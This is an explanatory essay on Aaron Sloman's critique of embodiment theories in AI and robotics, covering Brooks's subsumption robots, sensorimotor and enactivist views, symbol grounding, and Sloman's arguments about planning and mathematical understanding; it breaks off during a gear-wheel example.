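# Aaron Sloman's critique of the over-emphasis on embodiment in AI and robotics

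## Brooks's robots, theories of embodiment and Sloman's starting point

In robotics and cognitive science, embodiment means having a body that senses and acts in the world. The word also refers to a family of theories that make the body central to cognition, which have influenced much research on robots since the mid-1980s. In 2009 the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman published a paper criticising the direction of this research. He agreed that a robot needs a body to perceive and act in the world, but denied that this truism determines how a robot must think. He argued that the emphasis on bodies had delayed progress towards human-like machines.

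That emphasis began as a reaction against an older way of building robots, often called sense-think-act. In this design, a perception program turns data from cameras and other sensors into a symbolic description of the surroundings. A planner then uses only that description to work out a sequence of actions that should reach the goal, and a motor program carries them out. Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972, moved about rooms and pushed boxes in this way.

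Rodney Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), came to think that the division of labour was itself the mistake. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) used the example of an old puzzle in which a monkey must climb on a box to reach some bananas. Programs for this puzzle work on a description that contains boxes, bananas and the relation of one thing being above another. That description is useless for deciding whether the bananas are rotten. Brooks argued that the right description of a scene depends on the task, so researchers were pursuing an impossible goal when they tried to build a general vision system that would pass complete descriptions to a reasoner. He also objected on engineering grounds that no single module in the classical design produces behaviour, so the builder has to join many of them before the robot does anything.

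### How one layer overrides another

Brooks's alternative, the subsumption architecture, divides the robot's control system into layers by behaviour. Each layer normally runs from sensors to motors, and the builder improves the robot by adding a layer on top of those that already work. The layers consist of small finite state machines, which share no memory. Each machine is in one of a few states and changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. This architecture is the core of behaviour-based robotics, and Brooks's first robot, Allen, used it with three layers.

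The lowest layer avoids obstacles. It treats each sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away from the object that returned it, and this force weakens with the square of the distance. The layer adds the forces as vectors, and if the total passes a threshold, the robot moves in that direction. A separate reflex stops the robot if something is right in front of it while it is rolling forward. With this layer alone, Allen stayed in the middle of a room until somebody came near, then moved away.

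The next layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds it generated a random heading, added it to the pushes from the obstacles, and sent on the sum in place of the avoidance layer's output. Because the sum included those pushes, Allen still swerved around chairs as it wandered. The halt reflex worked as before.

The top layer explores. It uses the sonar to look for distant places and sets a heading towards one of them, which replaces the random heading. Allen still turns away from obstacles, so it does not follow this heading exactly. The lower layers do not report these deviations, so the exploring layer reads the robot's odometry, the record of how far the wheels have carried it, and sends down corrections.

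A higher layer replaces a lower layer's messages through a wire that taps into one of the lower layer's wires. When a message arrives on the tap, it blocks the original messages for two clock ticks, about 0.08 seconds on most of the MIT robots, and travels on as though it had come from the original source. Brooks called this suppression. A related device, inhibition, blocks the original messages without replacing them. The higher layer must keep sending messages to stay in control, because the lower layer takes over again almost at once when they stop.

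No layer uses a shared map or list of objects. Herbert, a later robot that collected empty soda cans from desks, took this further. Its can-finding behaviour parked the robot with the arm facing a can but sent no message to the arm. The arm's own behaviours monitored the wheels and began to reach once the wheels stopped. The fingers closed on anything that came between them, so a person could hand Herbert a can. Brooks summed up this approach with the slogan "the world is its own best model", meaning that a robot that senses often enough does not need to store a description that may be out of date.

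### What Brooks claimed

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks argued that it would be unfair to conclude, just because elephants don't play chess, that they have no intelligence worth studying, and he asked for the same patience with his robots. But he also believed that his group had found, in principle, the foundation of intelligence, and he reported that grounding a system in the physical world soon removes the need for traditional symbolic representations. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he hypothesized that representation is the wrong unit for building the bulk of an intelligent system, and that explicit models of the world get in the way at the level of simple creatures. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), he named embodiment as one of two cornerstones of the new approach, along with situatedness, which means dealing directly with the surroundings of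 the moment.

Many readers thought Brooks opposed all representations. He protested that he had rejected traditional representation schemes and explicit representations of goals, but had left room for partial models of the world. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, a later study, reprints the passage. His robot Toto supports his account. Whenever Toto came upon a new landmark, such as a wall or a corridor, an idle behaviour became the "place" of that landmark and formed links with the behaviours for neighbouring places. Toto reached a goal by spreading activation from the goal along these links. Its map was a network of running processes, with no stored chart and no global path. This network still counts as a representation if the term covers any structure that carries information and can be used to reason, plan or control action.

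Brooks argued from the timing of evolution that abstract thought is a late and small addition. By his dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and the first fish and other vertebrates about 550 million years ago, so more than four-fifths of the history of life had passed before vertebrates appeared. He dated humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million years ago and writing to less than 5,000 years ago. He inferred that moving, sensing and staying alive took most of that time to evolve because they are the hard part, and that language and reason must be "rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available".

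Brooks saw that the same dates could be read the other way. Evolution may have sped up because it had arrived at symbols, in which case AI could skip the early stages and start with symbols. He replied that mobile robots built on symbols performed worse than his own. This reply is weak because it compares robots at getting about, where nobody doubts that sensing and reacting matter, and doesn't measure how much further machinery a plan or a proof requires. Elapsed time is also a doubtful guide to difficulty, since a long delay may only mean that some precondition was missing. Brooks acknowledged in 1990 that both schools had only vague hopes of generalising their successes, and that he had not solved the problem of making more than about a dozen behaviours work together.

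### Four views under one name

People often run Brooks's programme together with three others from philosophy and psychology, although the four differ in subject and in how much they deny. Behaviour-based robotics is a method for building machines, whereas sensorimotor contingency theory, which J. Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë set out in 2001, is an account of perception. A sensorimotor contingency is a regular relation between a perceiver's movements and the resulting changes in sensory input. For example, the image of a cup swells as one walks towards it and slides sideways as one turns one's head, while the sound of a radio follows other rules. O'Regan and Noë hold that seeing is exploring the world with a practical mastery of such rules. On their account, the brain need not build a detailed inner picture, since the eyes can return to the scene whenever a detail matters. This is close to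 Brooks's slogan, but O'Regan and Noë wanted to explain conscious experience, which was not the purpose of a robot like Allen.

Dynamical-systems accounts treat an animal and its environment as a coupled dynamical system, whose state changes continuously in step with sensors, effectors and surroundings. They hold that a theory of cognition should consist of equations describing those changes. The philosopher Tim van Gelder illustrated the idea in 1995 with the governor of a steam engine. Its weighted arms spin with the engine and rise as it speeds up, which narrows the throttle, slows the engine and lets the arms sink. Speed and arm angle determine each other at every instant, and no part of the device measures the speed, computes a correction and then issues a command.

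Enactivism goes furthest of these theories. In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch described cognition as an organism's active engagement with its environment. They held that the world an organism deals with takes shape through its own history of activity, and that inner representations therefore have no ready-made world to copy. They discussed Brooks's robots with approval, which may be one reason people confuse their view of living beings with his engineering method.

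Of the four, only enactivism rejects representation as the basis of cognition on principle. O'Regan and Noë reject the inner picture, but they credit the perceiver with knowledge of contingencies, which something in the brain has to hold. Brooks rejected central symbolic models but kept partial ones. Dynamicists disagree among themselves. Van Gelder denied that the arm angle represents the engine's speed, while others treat some states of a dynamical system as representations. Robotics is similarly divided. The paper *Embodied AI as Science* contrasts a strand that keeps the internal manipulation of representations, and uses the body to ground them, with a radical strand that takes all cognition to be body-based. An objection that defeats the radical strand may not defeat the other.

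### Sloman before 2009

Sloman came to robots through mathematics. His Oxford doctoral thesis, *Knowing and understanding* (1962), defended the Kantian view that some truths are both necessary and synthetic. A synthetic truth does not follow from logic and definitions alone, so on this view people can discover by thinking that something must be true even though no definition guarantees it. The thesis includes the sentence "Every three-sided figure is three-angled". A Kantian would point out that "side" does not mean "angle", yet anyone who understands the figure can know that the sentence is true without counting the angles of particular triangles.

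He carried this interest into AI while teaching at the University of Sussex. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two leading advocates of logic in AI, had proposed that a program should decide what to do by inferring in a formal language that a strategy will achieve its goal. Sloman (1971), in *Interactions between Philosophy and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that this was too narrow. Logic uses a kind of representation he called Fregean, after the logician Gottlob Frege. It builds complex expressions by applying functions to arguments, as in "the brother of (the wife of (Tom))", and the structure of the expression need not resemble the thing it refers to. In an analogical representation, such as a map, the properties of the parts and the relations between them stand for properties and relations of parts of the thing represented.

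Sloman insisted that reasoning with diagrams can be strictly valid. For example, if one drawing correctly shows circle A inside circle B, and another correctly shows B apart from circle C, then a third drawing with A and C apart must also be correct, whatever the circles stand for. In his general definition, the step from representations R₁, …, Rₙ to a representation R꜀ is valid when their structure and the rules for interpreting them guarantee that R꜀ represents anything that R₁, …, Rₙ all represent. Logical validity is the special case in which the representations are statements with truth-values.

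Analogical representations such as diagrams also had a practical advantage. A robot that has to lay a plank across a ditch could turn and shift an internal diagram by degrees, with small changes in the diagram matching small movements of the plank. With sentences it would have to revise many statements, because moving one object changes its relations to all the others. Sloman did not want to abandon logic. He credited Fregean systems with a generality that maps and models lack, and doubted that any analogical system could represent the facts of quantum physics. He also suggested, as an admirer of Brooks could have, that simulating our sensorimotor abilities efficiently might provide a basis for simulating more abstract ones.

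By the 1990s, Sloman had moved to the University of Birmingham, and his main concern was how the parts of a mind fit together. In *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?* (1998), he argued that the most important design choice is the overall architecture, in which many processes run at once and some may conflict. CoSy ("Cognitive Systems for Cognitive Assistants"), a project the European Commission funded from 2004 to 2008, let him pursue this with roboticists. The partners' distant goal was a robot with some of the abilities of a four- or five-year-old child. One of the partners was O'Regan, a founder of one of the disputed theories.

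The CoSy partners declined at the outset to take sides in the dispute over robots with purely reactive mechanisms, which respond to input without first representing the consequences. Their *Cognitive Systems Integrated Project Summary*, from April 2004, proposed to study the conditions under which each kind of mechanism is useful. They took a similar approach to the claim that robots need no representations. Every organism uses sensory information to select its actions, and some medium has to carry that information, so they preferred to ask which kinds of representation there are and what drawbacks each has.

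The robots they built were quite unlike Herbert. When a user asked the Explorer to find a book, its planner queried a store of concepts for the usual location of books and got "library". The robot drove there, searched the room, and came back to report where the book was, because it had no arm to fetch it. Sloman, who did not write the code, contributed a chapter to the project's final book, *Cognitive Systems* (2009), by Christensen, Sloman and colleagues. In it he described himself as a philosopher with substantial programming experience whose job was mostly to work out requirements, and he reported that the gap between those requirements and existing robots was even larger than the team had expected. He was as wary of relying on logic alone as he had been in 1971. He observed that a robot without full predicate logic will find it hard to express the thought that there is no tiger in the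 room, but that one with only logical forms of representation may be seriously handicapped on other problems.

The 2009 paper grew out of this work and cites about ten of the project's papers and reports, along with Brooks's paper on elephants. In it Sloman separates the truism about bodies from three premises he considers false, then turns to what robotics had neglected. He was mainly concerned with scientific progress. In *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, he distinguished researchers who want useful machines from those who want to understand the general principles of information processing, in nature as well as in computers. His own interest was in understanding, so a robot's commercial success need not count for much as progress.

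Sloman thought that researchers routinely underestimated the work of stating requirements. They set themselves goals such as recognising everyday objects in everyday situations, or promised "robustness", which means different things for a theorem prover and a lawnmower. In *Metrics and Targets for a Grand Challenge Project*, he instead proposed a very large number of carefully designed scenarios for a child-like robot. In the CoSy book, he wanted some of these to be as detailed as a film script, and he wanted researchers to order them by difficulty and work backwards from the distant ones to something they could attempt now. He asked roboticists what a human-like robot must be able to do, and what it would have to represent to do it.

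## The truism about bodies and the three premises Sloman rejects

A robot that perceives and acts in the world must have a body. Sloman called this a tautology. Anyone who understands the words can see that it is true, and no experiment could count against it, so very little follows from it. It doesn't settle what shape the body should have, what the robot should represent, or how much its thinking should depend on what its sensors are currently detecting. Any argument from the truism to a conclusion about these matters needs a further premise.

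In the 2009 paper, Sloman rejected three such premises. The first is that intelligence, or at least human intelligence, requires a particular type of body. The second is that all cognition concerns sensorimotor interactions, in which an agent's movements and sensations affect each other. The third is that all cognition takes place in dynamical systems closely coupled with the agent's sensors and effectors (the parts it acts with). A theorist can accept one of these without the others. For example, someone might hold that all thought runs on closely coupled systems but that it doesn't matter whether the body has hands or wheels.

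The truism also doesn't cover every intelligent system. In his chapter for Christensen and colleagues, Sloman observed that a program dealing only with a financial database, mathematical proofs or a board game needs neither a body nor knowledge of where it is. He thought embodiment matters to human cognition mainly because it places us in a world that extends far beyond what we can sense or touch at any one time. We have to plan for the parts out of reach, ask about them and use them to explain what we see. He complained that much research on embodied robots had instead concentrated on the narrow problem of learning how movements and sensations are related.

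### Different bodies

Crows, elephants and octopuses all solve problems, so it is hard to believe that intelligence in general needs one type of body. The claim that human intelligence needs a human body is more plausible. Brooks similarly argued in the 1990s, when his group was building a humanoid robot called Cog, that a robot would need a humanlike body to develop humanlike representations.

Sloman's counterexamples are people with very unusual bodies, such as those born blind or without limbs, and conjoined twins who share a torso and legs. He mentions the artist Alison Lapper, who was born without arms and with shortened legs. Such people can learn to think about distant places, make plans and test theories like anyone else. Human intelligence therefore doesn't require sight, arms or a torso of one's own.

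A defender of embodiment can reply that all these people still have bodies, and use them. A blind child explores by touch and sound, and a child without arms may pick things up with her feet. The examples therefore rule out a list of required organs, but not the weaker requirement that a mind needs some body rich enough to explore with. Sloman's argument also doesn't count against findings that bodies influence thought without being necessary for it. For example, Daniel Casasanto reported in 2009 that right-handers tend to associate good things with the right side of space and left-handers with the left.

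A more serious difficulty comes from Sloman's own work. In *Long Term Requirements for Cognitive Robotics*, Sloman, Wyatt and colleagues (2006) suggested that even people born blind or limbless rely on brain mechanisms that evolved in animals that saw and handled three-dimensional objects. They thought that millions of years of such evolution had probably affected how blind people learn, though they listed the claim among their open questions. *Controversies in Cognitive Systems Research*, a UK Computing Research Grand Challenges website that Sloman and David Vernon were to edit, includes the same idea as a question: is it perhaps more important that your ancestors had bodies?

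If so, Lapper is weaker evidence than she first appears. She inherited a brain from ancestors with hands, so her abilities cannot show that a mind could develop without any history of handling things. A robot has no ancestors, so it must learn what evolution gave us or its designers must build it in. In *Ontologies for Baby Animals and Robots*, Sloman (2009) criticised Alan Turing for hoping in 1950 that a child's brain would turn out to be something like a notebook with lots of blank sheets. He sided with John McCarthy, who held that evolution equips babies with innate prejudices that correspond to lasting facts about the world. On this view, a robot needs the information that ancestral bodies helped to gather, and a designer might supply it without copying the bodies. That seems possible, but cases like Lapper's cannot establish it, because people inherit that information.

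Embodiment researchers also argue that body type matters because a well-chosen body leaves the robot with less to work out. A compliant wrist gives a little under pressure, so a robot can slide a peg into a hole without calculating the exact angle. Sloman thought this argument overlooked how bodies place greater demands on perception, planning and control as they acquire more parts that can move independently and work together on complicated objects. The two points are compatible, since a compliant wrist can simplify one movement even though a second arm multiplies the movements to choose from. But a robot with humanlike hands will face many such choices, and compliance doesn't remove the need to make them.

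### One grasp, many sensations

Hands also provide Sloman's best argument against the idea that all cognition concerns sensorimotor interaction. Many animals grasp things with their mouths or beaks. Their eyes sit in a nearly fixed position relative to their jaws, so the image changes in much the same way each time they close in on food. Such an animal could get by with a rule connecting that visual pattern to a bite. Sloman and colleagues pointed out that once a species has hands that move independently of its head, the same action can produce an enormous variety of visual patterns.

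The cases share a spatial relation in which two surfaces move towards each other with an object between them. The surfaces may be a palm and a thumb, two hands, or an upper and a lower jaw, and they may belong to somebody else. A mother who sees a predator about to seize her young needs to recognise what is about to happen, even though she feels no pressure and sends no commands to the predator's jaws.

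Sloman calls a concept somatic if it refers to an agent's own sensory and motor signals, and exosomatic if it refers to things and processes that could exist without the agent. In a later version of *Ontologies For Baby Animals and Robots*, Sloman (2009) assigned purely somatic concepts to the simplest organisms. He also added meta-semantic concepts, which refer to things that themselves represent something, such as another animal's beliefs. A somatic concept of grasping would have to cover many signal patterns that have little in common. With an exosomatic concept of grasping, an animal that has learned what happens when it twists something between its teeth can apply the lesson to its hands, or to another animal's.

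The exosomatic concept also saves memory. A person looking at a cup can see roughly how to angle finger and thumb at any point on the rim or handle. Sloman and colleagues argued that a robot could never store a separate sensorimotor correlation for every such case, because there are too many surfaces and orientations. In his chapter for Christensen and colleagues, Sloman gave the similar example of a video with 1,000 frames of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, which contains a billion coloured cells. Three sentences can describe it if they refer to a blue blob that pulsates as it moves right and a red triangle that passes behind it, and the same sentences fit countless other videos. This description requires more sophisticated concepts, including that of an object that continues to exist while hidden.

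He also used the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. He argued that since the image doesn't change, the viewer must be representing something that is not in the image. This argument is weaker, because a sensorimotor theorist can say that the two ways of seeing the cube differ in what the viewer expects to see if she moves her head.

A more general version of this reply is that O'Regan and Noë's rules for how a cup looks to a moving perceiver seem to be about the cup as much as about the perceiver. Sloman and colleagues acknowledged that "sensorimotor contingency" is ambiguous, and that some people also use it for regularities in the environment. A sensorimotor theorist who uses the term in this wider sense can accept exosomatic concepts.

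A theorist who keeps to the narrower usage can still argue that sensorimotor signals are enough to discover the outside world. David Philipona, O'Regan and Jean-Pierre Nadal gave a demonstration in 2003 with a simulated organism that had no information about what its sensors and motors were for. When an object moves, an organism can sometimes cancel the resulting change in its sensory input by moving too, as we do when we follow a passing car with our eyes. By analysing which changes it could cancel, the program worked out how many independent ways a rigid object can move. In ordinary space there are six, three for shifting and three for turning.

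Sloman knew this line of work, because Philipona and O'Regan contributed a chapter on it to the same book by Christensen and colleagues. He replied that methods that reduce the number of dimensions in the data may be useful but cannot add new ones, and that a perceiver has to add one to interpret flat motion in an image as a solid object turning in depth.

The simulation weakens his case, since the organism learned something about the space around it from its signals alone. But knowing how many ways things can move falls far short of representing the far side of a cup. The premise also concerns what cognition is about, which is separate from how an agent acquires its concepts. Astronomers' theories are about stars, even though astronomers learn about stars from light that reaches their instruments. Sloman and colleagues left open whether the tendency to represent three-dimensional objects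 is innate or develops from a general ability to compress information. If it develops from compression, exosomatic concepts originate as sensorimotor theorists claim but still refer to what Sloman says they do.

### Symbol grounding

Sloman's objection to symbol-grounding theory depends on the same distinction. Stevan Harnad, who posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990, compared a program that only manipulates symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads to more symbols that the learner doesn't understand. Harnad proposed connecting the basic symbols to categories that the system can recognise with its senses, then combining those symbols to define the rest. A system that can recognise horses and stripes could then learn what "zebra" means from the description "a horse with stripes", before it encounters one.

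In his chapter for Christensen and colleagues, Sloman called this theory a serious impediment to progress. He argued that the most important new concepts are not combinations of old ones. Nobody could have defined "atom" in the vocabulary available before atomic theory. Scientists introduced the concept as part of the theory and connected it to older concepts through what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called meaning postulates, which relate the new terms to the old without defining them. Sloman thought children must extend their concepts in a similar way. He preferred to speak of tethering, in which a symbol gets much of its meaning from its role in a theory, and a limited number of links to observation and action tie the theory to the world.

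This account works well for atoms, but it still requires contact with the world. The structure of a theory usually fits many possible worlds, and only the tethers pick out ours. Harnad never required a direct sensory link for every word. He and Sloman disagree about whether a system can form all its other concepts by combining the ones it can recognise, and the history of science favours Sloman.

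### Thinking while lying still

A body is obviously important to someone who is climbing a tree or escaping a predator. UK Computing Research Grand Challenges asked on the controversies website how important it is when you are lying flat on your back solving a mathematical problem. The example challenges the premise that all cognition takes place in closely coupled systems. Van Gelder's steam governor works only when connected to the engine, but someone working out whether there is a largest prime number can close her eyes and go from one step to the next without anything in the room having to change. She is still breathing and feeling the mattress, but neither explains why she drew one conclusion rather than another.

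Sloman objected to the close coupling, not to dynamical systems as such. He proposed a system of many layers, most of them not coupled to the environment, in which some parts can refer to things the agent cannot sense, such as past, distant or hypothetical events. In the version he gave in the book by Christensen and colleagues, some parts are dormant while others run at different speeds. Some change continuously and others in discrete steps. A network of constraints connects them, so a change in one part limits the states other parts can take.

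Sloman gave an example from his work on vision in the 1970s, a picture of a word in overlapping outline capitals, made of dots and cluttered with stray marks. One process groups dots into lines, and another groups lines into flat bars, some of which partly hide others. Further processes look for letters and for a word. All of these run at once, without waiting for the lower ones to finish. If the letters found so far suggest a word, that limits what the remaining letters can be and may then settle which of two bars lies in front. In a system like this, the parts furthest from the senses could keep working when the eyes are shut.

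Sloman presented this as a sketch. He said it was an unsolved question which forms of representation could support these processes. The CoSy robots had only primitive versions of the layers.

Many embodiment theorists would say instead that the person lying still is using her sensorimotor systems offline, with no current input or actual movement. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argued in 1999 that to think of a chair is to partly re-enact the states of seeing one and sitting in one. Pezzulo (2011), in *Grounding Procedural and Declarative Knowledge*, gave the example of a mechanic who takes a motor apart in her mind before doing it in practice.

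Grush (2004), in *The emulation theory of representation*, proposed that when you reach for something, your brain sends commands to the muscles and a copy to an internal model of the body, which predicts the sensory feedback before it arrives. On his account, imagery results when the brain runs the model but holds back the commands to the muscles. There is some evidence that imagination draws on motor systems. Mark Wexler, Stephen Kosslyn and Alain Berthoz found in 1998 that people rotate an imagined shape faster when they are turning a joystick in the same direction than in the opposite one.

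So a motionless thinker may be using much of the machinery she uses for moving. But this reply is inconsistent with the premise it was meant to defend, because a model running offline is no longer closely coupled with sensors and effectors. The model is useful for thinking because it can depart from what they are doing.

Sloman (2011), in *Comments on “The Emulating Interview... with Rick Grush”*, described his own views as very close to Grush's. He objected mainly to Grush's statement that a model represents something by standing in for it. You can't eat your information about a banana, and you can't learn from a cake how to bake another, as you can from a recipe. A thinker also takes representations apart, compares them and recombines them, which she usually doesn't do to the objects themselves. Sloman also distinguished finding out what would happen from understanding why it must happen,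 which matters a great deal for mathematics.

Absence is a simpler test, because a mental image of a room with no tiger in it looks just like an image of the room formed by someone who never thought about tigers. Barsalou answered that the thinker simulates a tiger and finds that the simulation doesn't match the room. This may well work, but it requires the thinker to compare the two and register the mismatch, which is more than re-enacting a perception.

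### Who holds these premises?

All three premises are sweeping, and two of them begin with "all cognition". An obvious objection is that Sloman was attacking a straw man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* describes the field as a loose-knit family of research programmes that often share a commitment to criticising or even replacing traditional approaches. Such a loose group is unlikely to agree on any universal claim. In the book by Christensen and colleagues, Sloman wrote that there were some exceptions to his complaint but didn't name them.

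Barsalou is one, since his theory of perceptual symbol systems is a theory of representations. Grush is another. In the interview Sloman was commenting on, Grush said that cognition is based on motor engagement, but also that representation and cognition can take place entirely in the brain.

Others came much closer to what Sloman described. Van Gelder wrote in 1995 that the true cognitive system is a single system embracing the nervous system, the body and the environment, which is very nearly the premise about close coupling. Brooks's argument for Cog is a version of the premise about body type. The claim that all cognition concerns sensorimotor interaction is the hardest of the three to find in print. Even Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who defend a radical form of enactivism, deny only that basic minds have representational content, and accept that people who have learned a language do.

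Sloman's arguments therefore work against some radical theorists but not against the moderates, who accept representations in principle. Against them he needs a different complaint, that they have done little to explain the kinds of thinking that depend on representations most. Sloman said something like this in 2011. He allowed that embodied theories may be a good approximation to the cognition of many insects and microbes, but objected that their authors ignore the variety of thinking that can come before, during and after an action. Even some small animals may be exceptions. Sloman and colleagues pointed to the Portia spider, which sometimes loses sight of its prey while stalking it by a roundabout route.

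### The enactive diagnosis

Some enactivists agree with Sloman that embodied AI is inadequate, but for nearly the opposite reason. Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke argued in *Enactive artificial intelligence* (2009) that giving a robot a body and a sensorimotor loop is not enough, because nothing that happens to the robot matters to it. A robot steers towards a charging station because an engineer gave it that goal. A living cell must keep rebuilding itself or die, so sugar and poison mean something from its own point of view.

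Froese and Ziemke set two conditions for an artificial agent to have a perspective of its own. It must produce and maintain itself as a distinct system, which they call constitutive autonomy. It must also be adaptive, meaning that it regulates its interactions with the environment according to what it needs to keep existing. They recognised that engineers were far from meeting these conditions.

Sloman also wanted robots to have their own motives, but he expected these to come from the architecture. In his chapter for Christensen and colleagues, he described a mechanism that detects a strange noise and adds the goal of investigating it to the robot's current motives, without promising a reward. Froese and Ziemke could object that the noise still doesn't matter to the robot, since the robot has nothing to lose by ignoring it. Sloman doesn't answer this objection in that chapter. But their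 conditions don't help with his problem either. A bacterium that maintains its membrane and swims towards sugar seems to satisfy both conditions, but it can't think about where the sugar was yesterday.

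## The neglected abilities: planning and mathematical understanding

An organism that goes back for sugar it found yesterday must represent something it isn't sensing and work out what would follow from acting on it. In *Philosophical Robotics*, his chapter for the CoSy book, Sloman divided the mechanisms of minds into three layers, partly by whether they can do this.

The reactive layer, which evolved earliest, responds without first representing the consequences, but it can still be complicated. A reactive mechanism may learn, use feedback, respond to its own energy level, or trigger prolonged behavior such as running away. The deliberative layer represents possible actions and their consequences and compares them before choosing. Some deliberative mechanisms compare whole sequences of actions, as many of the earliest AI programs did.

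The third layer, meta-management, monitors, evaluates and partly controls the system's own thinking. In Sloman's account, it also represents what other individuals think. If you know that someone has mistaken a bush for a hungry lion, you can work out that they may want to run away, and tell them it is only a bush. To do this you must represent their belief without acting on it as if it were your own. John McCarthy wanted to handle such cases by adding special operators to logic. Sloman preferred to keep the other person's belief in a part of the system where it lacks the normal effects of a belief.

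Some reactive systems look as though they deliberate. Sloman called a mechanism proto-deliberative if several responses compete and some method of evaluation picks the winner, but nothing represents what would happen next. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh gave a good example in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991), a criticism of Brooks. He imagined a robot that opens the refrigerator and takes whatever satisfies its strongest want. If it is more hungry than thirsty, it takes the sandwich without considering that there will be none left for lunch.

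### Where Brooks's robots fit

Sloman's CogAff scheme crosses the three layers with three columns, for perception, central processing and action, to make a grid of nine boxes. Researchers can compare architectures by which boxes they fill and how they connect them. Sloman called the sense-think-act design an Omega architecture because information rises through the layers and commands descend, in a path shaped like the Greek letter Ω. H-CogAff, his proposal for a human-like mind, fills all nine boxes, which work at the same time, and adds an alarm system that can quickly redirect the rest of the system.

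A purely reactive robot with Brooks's subsumption architecture uses only the bottom row. Brooks's robot Allen had three layers of its own, but all three belong to Sloman's reactive layer because none of them compared the consequences of moving in different directions. Sloman did credit subsumption in 2008 as an example of control running at several levels at once.

Toto, the robot that built a network of landmarks, seems to fall between Sloman's layers, a possibility he allowed for. It could head for places it couldn't currently sense, but it never listed two routes and compared them. Sloman also pointed out that every deliberative mechanism must ultimately consist of reactive ones, so a planner could in principle be a large collection of Brooks's finite state machines. The dispute is about whether someone who keeps adding behaviours to a robot will ever build a planner without aiming to.

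### Why planning needs categories

Suppose a robot has five possible actions at each step and plans four steps ahead. There are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 sequences, and a computer can easily check them all. If the robot instead distinguishes 100 actions, such as 100 angles for its arm, there are 100 million sequences. If every possible angle counts as a different action, there are infinitely many sequences, so the computer can't check them all.

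Sloman argued that exploring branching futures depends on dividing sensory information into discrete categories. Categories also make it easier to learn what leads to what. A robot with the categories "cup at the edge" and "push" can learn once that pushing the cup makes it fall, rather than learning this separately for every position of the cup.

One objection is that robots do plan continuous movements. A program can start with a rough path for an arm and improve it by small adjustments, without listing the alternatives. But if a post is in the way, small adjustments can't turn a path on its left into one on its right without moving the arm through the post, so something has to choose a side or try both. A coarse set of categories, however, may leave out the one angle that would have worked. A capable robot probably needs discrete choices for the outline of a plan and continuous control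 for the details, which is compatible with Sloman's mixture of mechanisms.

Sloman made the same point about categories in his 2011 comments on Grush. Grush had compared mental models to a spare chess board on which a player tries out moves before making one. Sloman replied that using a chess program to explore moves is very different from playing against it. When exploring, a player can go back to options she has already tried and compare their advantages, whereas a program playing against her is trying to beat her. Grush had already accepted part of this, saying that the model doesn't make the inference by itself and that the player has to know the position on the spare board is hypothetical. The two therefore disagree less about what planning involves than about whether "standing in" is a good description of it.

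### Kirsh's criticism and Brooks's answer

Kirsh asked in 1991 whether 97 per cent of human activity could really be free of concepts. On his definition, someone who has a concept can pick out what different situations have in common and combine the concept with others. A person with the concept of red can think of red apples and red paint, even if there is no paint in the room.

Kirsh conceded a good deal to Brooks. A player can finish a jigsaw puzzle by looking carefully, without thinking ahead, because whether a piece fits depends on the edges around the gap, and a correct placement never spoils a later one. Laying a tea tray does require thinking ahead, because the best place for the first plate depends on how many things are still to come, how well they stack, and whether the pile will stay up on the way to the parlour. Kirsh thought people also need concepts to predict what others will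 do, take precautions, follow advice and do creative things, including much of their talking.

If one event reliably follows another, a finite state machine can prepare for the second by entering a suitable state. Kirsh saw a difficulty when the present could lead to several futures that call for opposite actions. A designer might try to provide a suitable state for every case, but the designer would then have used concepts to work out the answers for the robot.

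Sloman's case is less secure on speed. He took Brooks to be claiming that searching an organised memory takes too long for most actions, and admitted that nobody could settle this without knowing how fast a particular creature's memory is. But he had a good counterexample in speech, where a speaker chooses among dozens of words within a fraction of a second.

Brooks (1997), in *From earwigs to humans*, acknowledged that behaviour-based robots had mostly copied how insects move and navigate, and had done very little difficult manipulation. He expected that trying to scale up from insects to humans would lead to a very different account of intelligence rather than a return to traditional AI, and he hoped to find out with Cog. This was a reasonable approach to try, but it didn't show how a robot would lay the tray. Cog learned by trial and error to point its arm at something it was looking at,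 and Sloman thought robotics was already studying this kind of relation between eye and arm too much.

Kirsh and Sloman wanted similar abilities, though Kirsh gave language a larger role in how those abilities develop. Sloman and colleagues argued that young children must have internal languages for perceiving and planning before they can learn to talk, and that some other animals must have them too. One of their examples was Betty, a New Caledonian crow that bent wire into hooks. Betty is weaker evidence now, because Christian Rutz and colleagues reported in 2016 that wild crows of her species bend twigs when making tools, so she may have been following a natural habit.

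### Possibilities for no one in particular

Planning requires an agent to recognise what is possible. Gibson's affordances are possibilities for a particular agent, such as grasping a cup if it has hands. Sloman thought this idea was profoundly important but too narrow. Someone looking at a tree can see how a branch could move in the breeze and how other branches would stop it, even if she couldn't move the branch herself and has no reason to care. Sloman called such possibilities and constraints proto-affordances, of which an agent's own affordances are a small subset. The rest don't concern the perceiver's own signals, so perceiving them requires exosomatic concepts.

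He also described epistemic affordances, which concern the information a situation makes available. A thirsty person who can't tell whether a mug contains water may realise that standing up would let her see inside. Similarly, someone moving a pencil sideways towards a mug that lies on its side, unsure whether the pencil will go in or hit the rim, can raise or lower it until the answer is obvious. Sloman thought robots could often do this instead of calculating with probabilities.

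People perceive possibilities that aren't for anyone in particular. Gibson defined affordances by reference to an agent, so a follower of his could fairly object to calling these possibilities affordances. Sloman thought that reasoning about how they interact leads to mathematics. In *Kantian philosophy of mathematics and young robots* (2008), he argued that the mechanisms a child needs for thinking about three-dimensional structures and processes are also the core of geometrical and topological reasoning.

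### Why the gears must turn in opposite directions

Sloman illustrated mathematical understanding in 2011 with two meshed gear wheels on fixed axes. A toddler who plays with them may discover that they always turn in opposite directions, but have no idea why. An older person can see that the wheels must turn in opposite directions.

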